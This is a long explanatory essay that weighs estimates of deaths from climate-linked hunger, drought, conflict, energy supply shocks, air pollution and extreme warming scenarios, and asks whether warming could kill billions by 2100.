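*Global climate change and human health* cites a projection that climate change will reduce the food available per person by 3.2% and cause 529,000 additional deaths by 2050. The projection comes from a 2016 *Lancet* study by Marco Springmann and colleagues at the University of Oxford. They fed estimates of future crop yields into a model of world food trade to work out what people in each region would eat, then calculated how those diets would change adults' risk of disease. They compared 2050 under high emissions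 with a 2050 without climate change.

Eating less fruit and vegetables, which raises the risk of heart disease, stroke and cancer, causes about twice as many of the 529,000 deaths as being underweight, so most of them have little to do with famine. In the model, people still eat better in 2050 than they did in 2010, but with climate change this improvement saves about 28% fewer lives. The uncertainty range for the deaths is 314,000 to 736,000, which doesn't account for possible errors in the economic forecasts.

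Projections for children use a different method. *More Lack in the World* (Spivey, 2011) describes a model that predicts stunting (being too short for one's age) from a country's food supply and income. The researchers ran it with and without climate change and took the difference. In 2014, WHO used a similar approach to project that climate change would cause about 95,000 child deaths from undernutrition in 2030 and 85,000 in 2050.

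Researchers have since improved the crop estimates more than the death estimates. In a 2025 *Nature* study, Andrew Hultgren and colleagues used data on farm output from more than 12,000 regions. They found that each further degree of warming lowers world food production by about 120 calories per person per day, or 4.4% of recommended consumption, even after farmers adapt. Springmann's 3.2% therefore does not look exaggerated. His estimate of how many deaths would follow from the loss of food is less reliable, because it depends on how much people earn in 2050 and what they choose to eat.

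### Somalia's droughts

In Somalia, a drought that began in 2020 lasted longer than the 2011 drought but killed fewer people. Francesco Checchi and Courtland Robinson estimated that the 2011 drought and the famine that followed caused about 258,000 excess deaths, roughly half of them among children under five. The armed group al-Shabaab had expelled aid agencies from much of the south, and American anti-terrorism law discouraged donors from sending food to areas the group controlled.

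Between 2020 and 2023, the rains in Somalia failed for five seasons in a row, the longest run in at least 40 years. Researchers at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine and Imperial College London estimated 43,000 excess deaths in 2022, half of them among young children. That figure covers a single year, so the gap between the two droughts' death tolls is somewhat smaller than it looks. But donors sent far more aid this time, and sent it earlier, and Somalia avoided a declaration of famine.

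Warming clearly contributed to the longer drought. World Weather Attribution, a group that studies the role of climate change in extreme weather, found that warming had made a drought of that severity in the region about 100 times more likely, mainly because hotter air dries out the soil. Without warming, the same rainfall would not have caused a drought by the group's measure. All 43,000 deaths could therefore count as climate deaths, and most could also count as deaths from war and poverty, because a peaceful and richer Somalia would have bought food.

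By 2026, Somalia had had two more consecutive droughts. In March, Carl Skau of the WFP said the country was heading for famine and the agency lacked the money to help 700,000 people there, according to Business Standard's *WFP warns West Asia war could drive global hunger to record levels*. The WFP's resources had fallen by 40% the year before. About 6.5 million Somalis, a third of the population, faced severe hunger in 2026, according to Reuters' *Middle East conflict pushing millions into hunger, UN World Food Programme says* (2026).

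War can also cause famine when the weather plays little part. In 2025, monitors declared famine in Sudan and Gaza, both war zones. NDTV Profit notes that this was the first time they had declared famine in two places at once. *Food insecurity rises in global South as Strait of Hormuz remains closed* (The National, 2026) reports that by April 2026, three years of civil war had left more than 25 million people in Sudan malnourished, while donors had provided only 16% of the money the country needed. Although Sudan is hot and dry, it would be a mistake to attribute deaths from Sudan's famine to climate change.

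### Water and armed conflict

Governments rarely fight each other over water. Aaron Wolf of Oregon State University and his colleagues catalogued about 1,800 dealings between states over shared rivers from 1948 to 1999. Two-thirds were cooperative, and none was a declared war over water. The serious dispute is about whether water shortages cause civil wars and local violence.

In 2013, Solomon Hsiang, Marshall Burke and Edward Miguel combined the results of 60 studies and found that violence is more common when the weather is unusually hot or extreme. A shift of one standard deviation toward hotter or more extreme weather, roughly the difference between an ordinary year and a noticeably hot one, raised the frequency of conflict between groups by about 14%. They compared each place with itself over time, so permanent differences between countries can't explain the result.

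Halvard Buhaug and a large group of colleagues rejected that conclusion. They argued that the studies measured very different things, from land invasions to the fall of empires, and that the analysis gave too much weight to results that showed an effect. Other critics point out that researchers tend to study places that are already violent and easy to get data on, such as Kenya and Sudan. Studying only those places reveals little about dry countries that stay at peace.

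Syria shows how hard it is to test each step. Colin Kelley and colleagues argued in 2015 that warming had made the drought of 2007 to 2010 two to three times more likely, and that up to 1.5 million people left the countryside for crowded cities shortly before the uprising. Two years later, Jan Selby and colleagues checked the evidence and concluded that far fewer people had moved because of the drought. They also found no good evidence that the migrants had helped start the unrest. The Syrian government had also cut fuel and fertiliser subsidies during the drought, which would have driven farmers off the land even in a wetter year.

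In 2019, Katharine Mach and colleagues asked 11 experts from both sides of the debate how much climate affects armed conflict. The experts' best estimates were that climate had influenced 3–20% of the risk of armed conflict within countries over the past century. All of them ranked poverty, weak government and a history of violence as more important. They put the chance of a substantial increase in risk at 13% if the world warms by 2°C and 26% if it warms by 4°C.

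If fighting kills 200,000 people in a year and climate accounts for 5% of those deaths, climate causes 10,000 of them. This estimate is rough, because a share of risk is not exactly a share of deaths. It could also be several times too low, because wars kill many more people through hunger and disease than through combat. The experts' figures also include swings in the weather that would have occurred without global warming. A single large war between nuclear powers would make any such average meaningless, but no one has shown that a water shortage is likely to start one.

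### Running out of oil and gas

For most of the past century, people who feared a fuel shortage expected the ground to run out. *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book by Donella Meadows and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the fear famous. The authors calculated how long known reserves would last if consumption kept growing:

t = ln(1 + r × s) / r

Here s is the number of years the reserves would last if consumption stayed at its current level, r is the yearly growth in consumption, and t is the number of years until the reserves run out. For oil, s was 31 years and r was 3.9%, so t was about 20 years and oil would have run out around 1992. With five times the reserves, it would have lasted 50 years, until 2022.

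The oil did not run out on either date. Reserves include only oil that companies have found and can sell at a profit, and they grow when prices rise or drilling improves. Proven reserves are now more than three times the book's figure, although people have burned well over a trillion barrels since. Consumption also grew more slowly after the price shocks of the 1970s.

Meadows and colleagues presented those dates as illustrations, so it is unfair to treat them as forecasts. Their main result came from a computer model of population, industry, food, pollution and resources. If nothing changed, the model's population began to fall in the 21st century as food and medical care ran short. Gaya Herrington compared the model's scenarios with data up to about 2020 and found that some still fitted well. But the scenarios differ little until about now, so a good fit so far is weak evidence that the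 modelled collapse will follow.

M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, made a more precise forecast in 1956. He assumed that oil production follows a bell-shaped curve, which later writers described with this equation:

P = r × Q × (1 − Q/U)

P is yearly production, Q is all the oil produced so far, U is all the oil that people will ever produce, and r is now the early growth rate of production. Production peaks when half the oil has been produced. Hubbert predicted that American production would peak by about 1970, and it did peak that year. But shale drilling took production past the old record in 2018.

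Hubbert's world forecast was far too low. He set U at 1.25 trillion barrels, which gave a peak of about 34 million barrels a day around 2000. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises oil-importing countries, now expects demand to level off near 103 million barrels a day by 2030 under present policies, according to Shafaq News' *IEA: Hormuz disruptions cut oil supply by 2.8bn barrels* (2026). That is three times his peak. The IEA expects demand to level off because people will need less oil, while plenty remains in the ground.

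Depletion of oil and gas is unlikely to cause mass death this century. These fuels become scarce gradually and their prices rise as they do, which gives people time to use less or switch to something else.

### Sudden cuts in supply

A war or an embargo gives people no such time. In 2022, Russia cut its gas deliveries to Europe after invading Ukraine, and prices rose to several times their usual level. The *Economist* estimated that expensive energy killed about 68,000 people across 28 European countries in the winter of 2022–23, more than the recorded deaths from covid-19 in those months. It compared death rates between countries and years, allowing for temperature, flu and covid, and attributed part of the remaining difference to energy prices.

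Some of the deaths attributed to high prices in such a calculation could have had other causes. There is better evidence from the United States that high heating costs kill. Janjala Chirakijja, Seema Jayachandran and Pinchuan Ong studied the fall in gas prices in the late 2000s by comparing areas where people heat with gas to areas where they use electricity. Winter deaths fell more in the gas-heated areas, and the researchers estimated that cheaper gas prevented about 11,000 deaths a year. This makes it credible that high prices increased deaths in Europe, though the exact European estimate is not reliable. Russia's decision caused the shortage, and a mild winter and government subsidies reduced the number of deaths.

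The disruption of 2026 is much larger. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which a fifth of the world's oil and gas used to pass. By November, the world had lost 2.8 billion barrels of oil and 60 billion cubic metres of gas from the Gulf, the largest supply shock on record, according to Anews' *Hormuz supply shock reshaping how countries meet their energy needs* (2026). The Times of Israel's *Iran crisis largest threat to energy ever, agency warns* (2026) reports that Fatih Birol, the IEA's director, wrote that the crisis is far larger than the oil shocks of the 1970s.

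In north-west Nigeria, the price of petrol rose from 800 naira a litre in February to 1,400 in April. Associated Press' *Nigerian children pay the price for the Iran war* (2026) describes a taxi driver there who lost his work because of the price, and whose youngest child was diagnosed with malnutrition in April for the second time. One hospital in Sokoto was treating nearly 40 children who had recovered since February and then relapsed. The Iran war made things worse for families already in trouble because armed groups had kept farmers off their land for years, and the government had ended fuel subsidies and devalued the currency.

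In March, the WFP warned that another 45 million people could fall into acute hunger if oil stayed above $100 a barrel until mid-year. By June, the agency said this was happening, according to Reuters. Higher fuel prices also made aid more expensive. In Afghanistan, transport costs rose as much as fivefold, and deliveries that once took 10 days took up to 75. Skau had already said in March that people were dying there for lack of help.

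Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many people the 2026 disruption has killed. If acute hunger raised the yearly death rate by 2 per 1,000, another 45 million hungry people would mean 90,000 more deaths a year. If it raised the rate by 10 per 1,000, as it can where families run out of food entirely, there would be 450,000. These figures are illustrations, but they suggest that the hunger could kill many more people than the cold homes of 2022–23 did. Warming would cause none of these deaths, except among people already weakened by drought.

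### Gas, fertiliser and food

Gas shortages can lead to food shortages because factories make nitrogen fertiliser out of natural gas. They react the gas with steam to get hydrogen, then combine the hydrogen with nitrogen from the air to make ammonia:

N₂ + 3H₂ → 2NH₃

Much of the ammonia becomes urea, the most widely used nitrogen fertiliser. Fertiliser roughly doubles the world's farm output, according to agronomists cited in Hindustan Times' *Millions will go hungry if the Strait of Hormuz stays closed*. The Gulf supplies 30 to 35% of the world's urea exports and 20 to 30% of its ammonia exports.

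By mid-April 2026, the price of urea had risen 65% since the start of the war. Countries keep emergency stocks of oil but have no comparable system for fertiliser, and China was cutting its exports to protect its own farmers. Many Western farmers had stocks of fertiliser or could switch from maize to soya beans, which need less of it, but a farmer in central Afghanistan stopped using urea and expected a smaller harvest.

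Before the full effects were known, Germany's Kiel Institute modelled a complete closure of the strait. It found that world food prices would rise by nearly 3%, and by more in poor importing countries, according to Business Today's *Not just oil*. The data company Helios AI expected a rise of 12 to 18% by the end of the year if the disruption lasted six months. Kiel's model leaves out panic buying and speculation, which may explain part of the gap. Even a 3% rise would be painful for the poorest families, and an 18% rise would be disastrous.

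A fertiliser shortage takes months to cause hunger, because farmers need fertiliser at planting time but food runs short only after the harvest. This delay gives governments a chance to act. In May, the head of a UN task force said that five ships of fertiliser and raw materials a day would be enough to prevent the crisis for farmers, and that only political will was missing (Geo News, *Tens of millions risk hunger as Hormuz standoff blocks fertiliser*, 2026). The United States and Iran had still not agreed to the Hormuz fertiliser plan in mid-October, when an official warned that parts of Asia and Africa could face a food crisis unless they agreed within weeks (Wongcha-um and Ghoshal, *Failure to activate Hormuz fertilizer plan could trigger food crisis*, 2026).

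### Power failures in extreme weather

Weather can cut off electricity even when fuel is plentiful. In February 2021, a severe cold spell froze gas wells and power stations in Texas, and more than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power. The state's health department counted 246 deaths, most of them from the cold. BuzzFeed News compared total deaths that week with the usual number and estimated about 700. Texas had a similar failure in 2011, but its regulators had not required companies to protect their equipment against frost. Scientists disagree about whether warming in the Arctic makes such cold spells more likely, so policy is a better explanation for the deaths than climate change.

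Warming has a clearer role in power shortages during hot weather. Heat raises demand for cooling while reducing how much power lines can carry and making rivers too warm or too low to cool power stations. Brian Stone and colleagues simulated a blackout of several days in Phoenix during a heatwave and estimated that it would kill about 13,000 people, close to 1% of the city's population. No such disaster has happened yet. The projections for 2100 in the previous section assume that richer people will protect themselves from heat, mostly with air conditioning, so they don't account for power failures.

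Low rivers also reduce hydropower. In 2024, drought left so little water behind the Kariba dam that many Zambian homes had electricity for only a few hours a day. World Weather Attribution found that El Niño, a natural warming of the Pacific, was the main cause of the drought. The drought became a power crisis because Zambia depends on hydropower. Researchers have not reliably counted the deaths from such long, partial power cuts, which kill by spoiling vaccines, leaving clinics unlit and stopping pumps.

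### Deaths from burning fuel

Burning fossil fuels in power stations, factories and vehicles kills far more people each year than any of the fuel cuts described above. The Lancet Countdown's 2026 estimate is an average of 2.78 million deaths a year since 2016, according to Gândul's *Raportul Lancet Countdown 2026. Schimbările climatice accelerează criza globală de sănătate* (2026). Estado de Minas' *Aquecimento global põe a saúde sob pressão, e pesquisadores defendem uma medida* (2026) gives 2.73 million. Both figures are more than seven times the yearly heat deaths that the Countdown attributes to warming.

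Among other teams, Erin McDuffie and colleagues estimated roughly 1 million deaths for 2017, Jos Lelieveld and colleagues 5.1 million for 2019, and Karn Vohra and colleagues 8.7 million for 2018. All three teams estimate how much fine particles raise the risk of death and then apply the (R − 1)/R formula used for heat. They disagree mainly about R. McDuffie's team counted only a few diseases with a well-established link to dirty air, while the other two counted deaths from nearly all causes. Vohra's team also used a curve on which the risk keeps rising steeply in very polluted cities, where there are few long-term studies to check it.

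Using fuel kills more people than lacking it if "lacking fuel" means blackouts and unaffordable heating, which kill tens of thousands of people in a bad year. But many families burn wood, dung or coal indoors because they have no gas or electricity, and the smoke kills far more people. The Countdown attributed at least 2 million deaths to household solid fuels in 2023. Its previous edition gave 2.3 million for 2022 in 65 countries alone, according to Health Policy Watch's *Climate change is here and it's killing millions*. WHO has put the world total at around 3 million.

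These people die both from burning fuel and from lacking a cleaner one. If their deaths count as energy poverty, the two tolls are about equal, and which is larger depends on the estimate used for fossil fuels. The published counts therefore support a narrower claim, that fossil-fuel pollution kills far more people than interruptions in supply do. The 2026 crisis may also increase deaths from both kinds of smoke. The Hindustan Times reported that the price of cooking gas quintupled for one farmhand near Delhi, and the IEA expects high prices to slow the spread of cleaner stoves. Some Asian countries with large coal reserves may burn coal for longer.

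### Which deaths can be added to temperature deaths

A death toll can safely be added to the temperature deaths in the previous section only if warming causes the deaths and the temperature studies have not already counted them. Carleton and colleagues use deaths from all causes, so their data already include children who die of diarrhoea because of a hot summer, and villagers who starve within the year after heat ruins their crops. But their equation removes the effects of rainfall and of anything that hits a whole country at once, such as a jump in food prices. Most deaths from hunger caused by drought or food prices are therefore missing from their estimate and can be added.

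| Cause | Deaths a year | Add to temperature deaths? |
|---|---|---|
| Poorer adult diets due to climate change, 2050 | 529,000 | Yes |
| Child undernutrition due to climate change, 2050 | 85,000 | Yes, with a small overlap |
| Diarrhoea due to climate change, 2050 | 33,000 | No, much of it is probably there already |
| All unsafe water and sanitation, 2019 | 1.4 million | No, nearly all would occur without warming |
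| Outdoor pollution from fossil fuels | 1 to 8.7 million | No, warming does not cause it |
| Smoke from household fuels | 2 to 3 million | No, warming does not cause it |
| Costly heating in Europe, winter 2022–23 | 68,000 | No, a war caused the shortage |

Air pollution and heat can also contribute to the same death. In ten Indian cities, the added risk of death from fine particles was about five times as high at high temperatures, according to an analysis that Sakshi describes. Someone who dies on a hot, smoggy day could therefore be counted in both the pollution and heat totals. If a blackout during a heatwave kills people, any count based on that summer's records already includes them, but they would need to be added to a projection that assumes working air conditioners.

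The two hunger projections cover different age groups, so they can be added, giving about 610,000 deaths a year in 2050. Adding the Climate Impact Lab's larger figure for temperature, 430,000, brings the total to roughly a million a year. This is probably too high for current policies, because Springmann assumed high emissions, but it leaves out war and sudden disasters. It is about a tenth of the 10 million deaths a year that would add up to a billion in a century.

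## Could warming kill billions?

On present policies, warming will probably not kill billions of people by 2100. The projections in the previous sections come to roughly a million deaths a year around 2050, while two billion deaths by 2100 would require an average of about 27 million a year. Deaths could reach that rate if the world warmed far more than expected, or if moderate warming set off a breakdown in food supply or political order, which the mortality studies leave out. Researchers can roughly estimate the odds of extreme warming, but they have much less evidence for estimating the odds of such a breakdown.

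The danger depends on how much greenhouse gas people emit, how much the planet warms in response, and how much harm the warming does. Since about 2014, the worst cases for emissions and for the planet's response have come to look less likely, but scientists now expect more harm at any given temperature.

### How much people will emit

In its 2014 report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, used four paths for future emissions. The highest, RCP8.5, leads to more than 4°C of warming by 2100. Many of the most alarming projections are based on it, including the 7.3 million temperature deaths a year described earlier.

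Toby Ord argued in a 2024 talk that the world has clearly left that path and is heading for somewhere between the lowest two. One reason is cheap solar power. John Halstead, who wrote a book-length review of climate risk, notes that solar costs fell by 15% a year between 2010 and 2020, while none of nearly 3,000 model projections had shown a fall of more than 6% a year.

Kemp, Xu and colleagues were less ready to dismiss the highest emissions path in *Climate Endgame* (2022). They pointed out that it had matched total emissions up to then better than the other paths had, and that faster economic growth could make it more likely. But that match is weak evidence about 2100, because the paths diverge mostly later.

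### How much the planet will warm in response

Climate sensitivity is the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. In simplified form:

T = S × log₂(C / C₀)

T is the eventual warming, S is the sensitivity, C is the concentration of greenhouse gases and C₀ is the pre-industrial concentration. At the end of 2023, all greenhouse gases together had the same warming effect as 534 parts per million of carbon dioxide, compared with 275 in 1750. With a sensitivity of 3°C, holding concentrations at that level for centuries would cause about 2.9°C of warming if no other pollution offset it. The world has warmed by only 1.4°C so far because the deep ocean heats slowly and some pollution reflects sunlight. If people stopped emitting greenhouse gases, concentrations would fall and much of the remaining warming would not happen.

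Doubling carbon dioxide would by itself cause only about 1.2°C of warming. Feedbacks, such as extra water vapour and changes in cloud, add to this, but they are hard to measure. For about 40 years, scientists put the likely range for the total warming from a doubling, called climate sensitivity, at 1.5 to 4.5°C, with roughly a one in six chance that it was higher. In 2021, the IPCC narrowed the likely range to 2.5 to 4°C, with a central estimate of 3°C. It gave a 90% chance that the true value lies between 2 and 5°C.

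Ord distinguishes this good news from the fall in emissions, which made the future safer, because the research on sensitivity suggested that the danger had been smaller all along. Kemp and colleagues cite the same IPCC report for an 18% chance that sensitivity exceeds 4.5°C. That figure is hard to reconcile with the IPCC's ranges, which suggest a chance of about 17% of exceeding 4°C and 5% of exceeding 5°C. A chance of about 10% of exceeding 4.5°C would fit those ranges better.

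The upper half of the range is still plausible. *Parasol Lost*, a report by Trust, Bettis and colleagues (2026) for Britain's Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (IFoA), gives three reasons. Satellites show the planet gaining heat faster than most models predict. Some studies of ancient climates suggest a strong response to carbon dioxide. Warming has also sped up, from about 0.18°C per decade since the 1970s to 0.27°C in the last ten years.

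Part of that acceleration may come from cleaner air. Sulphur pollution reflects sunlight and has offset about 0.5°C of warming, so greenhouse gases alone would have caused about 1.9°C. If the pollution had instead offset 0.8°C, the same gases would have caused 2.2°C, and the climate would be more sensitive to them than the lower figure implies. Nobody yet knows how much of the recent acceleration will last, and Trust and colleagues acknowledge that temporary factors may explain some of it.

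### The chance of passing 4°C and 6°C

In 2021, Peiran Liu and Adrian Raftery of the University of Washington published a forecast for 2100 based on trends in each country's population, income and emissions. Their median was 2.8°C, the same as the UN's latest figure for current policies, with a 90% chance of a result between 2.1 and 3.9°C. The upper end is further from the median than the lower end, so a lognormal curve, which has a longer tail on the hot side, fits better than a symmetrical bell curve. On that curve, the chance of passing a temperature x is:

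P(T > x) = 1 − Φ(ln(x / m) / σ)

Here m is the median, σ is the spread, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. Liu and Raftery's range implies a spread of about 0.20. For 4°C, ln(4 / 2.8) / 0.20 is about 1.8, and about 4% of the curve lies above that point.

The table compares this with two alternatives. Halstead's figures are lower, with a median of 2.7°C and a 1 in 20 chance of passing 3.5°C. The last row keeps the 2.8°C median but widens the spread by half, because the models may omit feedbacks and governments may abandon their policies.

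| Forecast for 2100 | Above 3°C | Above 4°C | Above 6°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halstead's figures | 25% | 0.6% | less than 1 in a million |
| Liu and Raftery's range | 37% | 4% | less than 1 in 10,000 |
| Wider spread | 41% | 12% | about 1 in 180 |

The chance of passing 4°C is therefore probably a few percent, but could be over 10%. The figures for 6°C are much less reliable because they depend almost entirely on the assumed shape of the distribution's tail, where there is no data to check it.

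The same method shows how much the outlook for emissions has improved. In 2015, existing policies implied 3.6°C of warming. With a spread of 0.20, the chance of passing 4°C would have been about 30%, and the chance of passing 6°C about 0.5%. Both would have been higher with the wider range for climate sensitivity that scientists used then.

### How much harm each degree does

Ord's reasons for optimism concern emissions and climate sensitivity, but the IPCC has become more pessimistic about the harm done by a given amount of warming. Since 2001 it has rated five "reasons for concern": threatened ecosystems, extreme weather, the uneven distribution of harm, total damage, and abrupt or irreversible change. Kemp and colleagues note that each report has found greater risks at lower temperatures. By 2022 the IPCC rated the risk in all five categories as high or very high between 2 and 3°C of warming.

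Harm arriving at lower temperatures than expected could in principle cancel the improvement in emissions. Suppose the harm scientists once expected at 4°C will arrive at 3°C. In 2015, the chance of that harm would have seemed about 30%. Today, by Liu and Raftery's range, it would be 37%, the chance of reaching 3°C.

The ratings rose partly because researchers had more evidence, including damage already visible at about 1°C of warming. But the IPCC does not define "very high" risk by a number of deaths and can apply the term to the loss of coral reefs. Its 2022 diagram of the five concerns also assumes that people do little or nothing to adapt. The higher ratings are a good reason to expect more damage at 2 or 3°C than scientists did in 2014, but they don't show that a billion deaths have become more likely.

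### Extremes that few people have studied

Kemp and colleagues argue that researchers have neglected the worst cases. Studies have concentrated on warming of 1.5 and 2°C because governments chose those targets, and the IPCC has few estimates of worldwide damage at 3°C or more. Climate scientists also tend to avoid claims that might look alarmist.

The central worry is that one failure could trigger others. For example, a cyclone could destroy power lines, and a heatwave could then kill people who have no cooling. On a larger scale, several harvests could fail in the same year, leading exporters to ban grain sales to protect their own people and already weak governments to lose control. Warming could also raise the risk of war or disease, or leave humanity too weak to recover from another disaster.

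A study of the four main maize-exporting countries found that the chance of all four losing more than a tenth of their crop in the same year was 7% at 2°C of warming and 86% at 4°C. The study assumed that plant breeders would make no progress in developing heat-tolerant maize. Much of the world's maize feeds animals or becomes fuel, so the losses would not translate directly into hunger. But if they happened every year, importing countries would have far less protection against a bad harvest of their own.

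Kemp and colleagues also estimate that by 2070, if emissions are high and the population grows rapidly, about two billion people could live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C. Only about 30 million do now, mostly in the Sahara and on the Gulf coast. The estimate counts people exposed to heat, and how many of them would die depends heavily on their income, as the comparison of Kuwait and Djibouti showed. Many of the places that would become this hot have poor and unstable governments today.

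*Climate Endgame* proposes a research programme and does not estimate how likely any of this is. It makes a convincing case that the evidence is thin. This means the existing studies alone cannot justify a confident estimate, whether high or low, though it does not make a catastrophe likely.

### The actuaries' two billion deaths

The best-known figure in the billions comes from a table in an earlier IFoA report, *Planetary Solvency* (Trust, Saye and colleagues, 2025). The table ranks possible disasters from "limited" to "extreme". Its "catastrophic" row lists more than two billion deaths alongside warming of 2°C or more by 2050, and its "extreme" row lists more than four billion alongside 3°C or more.

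Trust and colleagues rate catastrophic warming by 2050 as highly likely. The one-page summary for policymakers, IFoA's *Planetary Solvency* risk outlook, lists over two billion deaths and warming of 2°C or more together as parts of its definition of catastrophic impacts. Both the rating and this definition make it easier to read the table as a forecast that 2°C of warming will kill two billion people.

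But the death tolls are round percentages of the world's population. Two billion is a quarter of 8 billion people, and four billion is half. The table gives the same percentages for lost economic output. Trust and colleagues say the table ranks possible impacts and is not a prediction. They left deaths out of their own risk ratings because they found too little research to support a rating.

They rate today's climate as "severe", the row that also lists more than 400 million deaths, but they rate today's deaths as "limited", the lowest level. Climate and deaths can therefore fall in different rows, so the world could reach 2°C in 2050 with far fewer than two billion deaths.

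Trust and colleagues have also lowered their estimate of the chance of very rapid warming. In 2025 they rated 3°C by 2050 as "possible to likely", which on their scale means a chance of 40 to 90%. Their 2026 report called it a low-probability scenario. The recent rate of warming supports the change. To reach 3°C by 2050 from 1.4°C today, the world would have to warm by about 0.67°C per decade, two and a half times the recent rate. At the recent rate, it would reach about 2°C.

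### Tipping points

A tipping point is a threshold beyond which part of the climate system keeps changing even if the warming stops. For example, as an ice sheet melts, its surface sinks into warmer air, which melts it further. The second Global Tipping Points report, published by an international group of scientists in October 2025, warned that the danger zone for several such changes begins at about 1.5°C of warming. It concluded that warm-water coral reefs were already passing their threshold.

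How many people a tipping point kills depends a great deal on how fast it happens. Modellers cited by Kemp and colleagues found that about 2°C of warming could make the loss of the West Antarctic ice sheet irreversible, and that 6 to 9°C could eventually melt enough of East Antarctica to raise the sea by over 40 metres. The rising water would destroy many of the world's largest cities, but these ice sheets would take centuries or millennia to melt, so most people would have time to leave.

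Other tipping points add to the warming itself. Thawing permafrost releases carbon dioxide and methane, and a dying Amazon forest stops absorbing carbon. In the most extreme case Kemp and colleagues mention, low clouds over the ocean break up, which warms the world by a further 8°C. In the simulation behind that figure, the clouds broke up at about 1,200 parts per million of carbon dioxide. The air now holds a little over 420, and current policies would leave it far below 1,200 in 2100.

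The greatest threat to food under moderate warming may be a collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), the system of currents that carries warm water north. Fresh water from melting ice makes the surface of the North Atlantic lighter, so less of it sinks, and this sinking helps drive the currents. A collapse would cool northern Europe and shift tropical rains. Trust and colleagues cite a study that found a collapse combined with 2.5°C of warming would cut the land suitable for wheat and for maize by about half.

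Trust and colleagues also report an estimated 45% chance that "key ocean current circulations" will collapse, possibly as early as 2040. That figure appears to come from work on the subpolar gyre, a smaller system of currents south of Greenland, so it probably isn't the chance that the whole AMOC will collapse.

In a 2025 study, Jonathan Baker and colleagues at Britain's Met Office tested 34 climate models with extreme levels of greenhouse gases or fresh water. The AMOC weakened in all of them but never stopped completely, because winds around Antarctica kept drawing deep water to the surface. Another 2025 study, by Sybren Drijfhout and colleagues, looked at model runs that continue well past 2100. The northern part of the circulation shut down in 70% of the runs with high emissions, 37% with intermediate emissions and 25% with low emissions. The change that led to the shutdown often came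 within the next few decades, but the shutdown came after 2100.

These results are compatible because Baker's team counted a very weak circulation as surviving. Together they suggest that the loss of farmland from an AMOC collapse would mostly affect people living in the next century. A count of deaths that stops at 2100 would exclude nearly all of this harm, even if decisions made before 2050 had caused it.

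### Six billion deaths from starvation

In 2023, Catherine Richards and two colleagues at the University of Cambridge published a simulation in which about six billion people starve by 2100. They started from the model behind *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 book discussed in the previous section, and modeled in more detail how a collapse in food production would affect different countries. Their scenario assumes 8 to 12°C of warming, which would happen only if people quickly burned all available fossil fuels or if feedbacks made the warming self-sustaining.

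Even with the widest spread in the table above, the chance of reaching 8°C by 2100 is about 1 in 4,000. The simulation therefore models an extremely unlikely scenario, and newspapers mislead their readers when they report the six billion figure without the temperature.

Critics also object that the simulation holds cropland fixed. When a region becomes too hot for its crops, the model counts the harvest as lost but doesn't add new farmland in Canada or Siberia as those places warm. This makes the death toll too high, though it is hard to say by how much. Northern soils are often thin or waterlogged, clearing the land takes decades, and the grain would help starving people in Nigeria only if someone shipped it to them.

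Heat alone would make such a world deadly, wherever people grew their food. In 2010, Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber calculated that with 11 or 12°C of warming, most of the places where people now live would at times be too hot and humid for a healthy person to survive outdoors. Warming of 12°C could plausibly kill billions, but the world is very unlikely to get that hot this century.

### The case that civilisation would survive

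Halstead's *Climate Change and Longtermism* (2022) is the most thorough argument that a climate apocalypse is unlikely. He considers farming, ecosystems, heat, sea level, tipping points, economic damage and war over several hundred pages. His best guess is that the indirect risk of existential catastrophe from climate change is about 1 in 100,000, and he says he struggles to get it above 1 in 1,000.

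He expects that the world will very probably produce more food in total with 4°C of warming than it does today, because better seeds, fertiliser and irrigation will raise yields faster than heat lowers them. If each further degree reduces food production by 4.4% of recommended calories, as a 2025 study by Hultgren and colleagues estimates, going from 1.4 to 4°C would reduce it by roughly 11%. Calories per person have risen by 20 to 50% in almost every region since 1961. An 11% loss would cause terrible hunger among people who can barely afford food now, but the world could still feed itself.

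This calculation assumes that each degree of warming does the same damage, which may not hold at high temperatures. It also describes an average year, while famines happen in bad years. Halstead accepts that harvests of some major crops may fail together more often, but replies that production would be much higher by then. This reply is strong as long as countries keep exporting food, but weak otherwise.

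Halstead also considers a period about 56 million years ago, when the world warmed by around 5°C over several thousand years. Many deep-sea species died out, but life on land mostly adapted or moved. The same is true of other warm periods in the last hundred million years. Halstead acknowledges that people are now heating the planet much faster. And although early mammals survived on a hotter planet, that doesn't show that one could support eight billion people who depend on a few crops.

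### Whether the models can show a collapse

Much of this reassurance comes from models that estimate the damage to each part of the economy and add it up. Trust and colleagues show that such estimates for 3°C of warming by 2100 range from a loss of 2% of the world's output to a loss of 44%. The lowest estimate assumes that warming will hardly affect 87% of the economy. The high estimates have problems too. In their risk ratings, Trust and colleagues use a loss of 19% by 2050, which comes from a *Nature* paper that the journal retracted in December 2025 after critics found faulty data.

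Most such models leave out war, mass migration and tipping points, and some cannot produce a recession however severe the shock. The mortality studies have a similar limit. Carleton and colleagues used data from years when governments and markets kept working, so their model could not predict a collapse even if warming could cause one.

Defenders of the models reply that warming would have to cause severe shortages of food, water or energy before it caused mass migration or war on a scale that could destroy states, and the models project only modest direct damage. On this view, leaving migration and war out of the models matters little, because the shortages that would lead to them are unlikely.

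The reply has force, but small shocks sometimes have large effects. In 2008, losses on American home loans nearly brought down the world's banks. The size of the first shock matters less than how fragile the system is when it strikes. A simple split makes the point:

P(collapse) = P(hot) × P(collapse if hot) + P(mild) × P(collapse if mild)

Suppose there is a 4% chance that warming exceeds 4°C, and that civilisation would collapse in 1 in 100 worlds that hot and 1 in 1,000 milder ones. The hot worlds then contribute 0.04 percentage points to the risk of collapse and the milder ones about 0.1, so most of the risk comes from milder warming. Climate models help to estimate the chance of exceeding 4°C, but no model gives a reliable figure for the chance of collapse in a milder world, which matters most here.

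Recent experience suggests this number is low. The covid-19 pandemic caused perhaps 15 to 30 million excess deaths, closed borders and shrank the world economy by about 3% in 2020, yet food trade continued and very few governments fell. Warming, however, will bring many shocks over decades, some before countries have recovered from the last one. The evidence supports calling a collapse unlikely, but it doesn't justify a figure as low as 1 in 100,000 unless recovery from a collapse is also nearly certain, which is a separate question.

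### Billions of deaths, the end of civilisation and extinction

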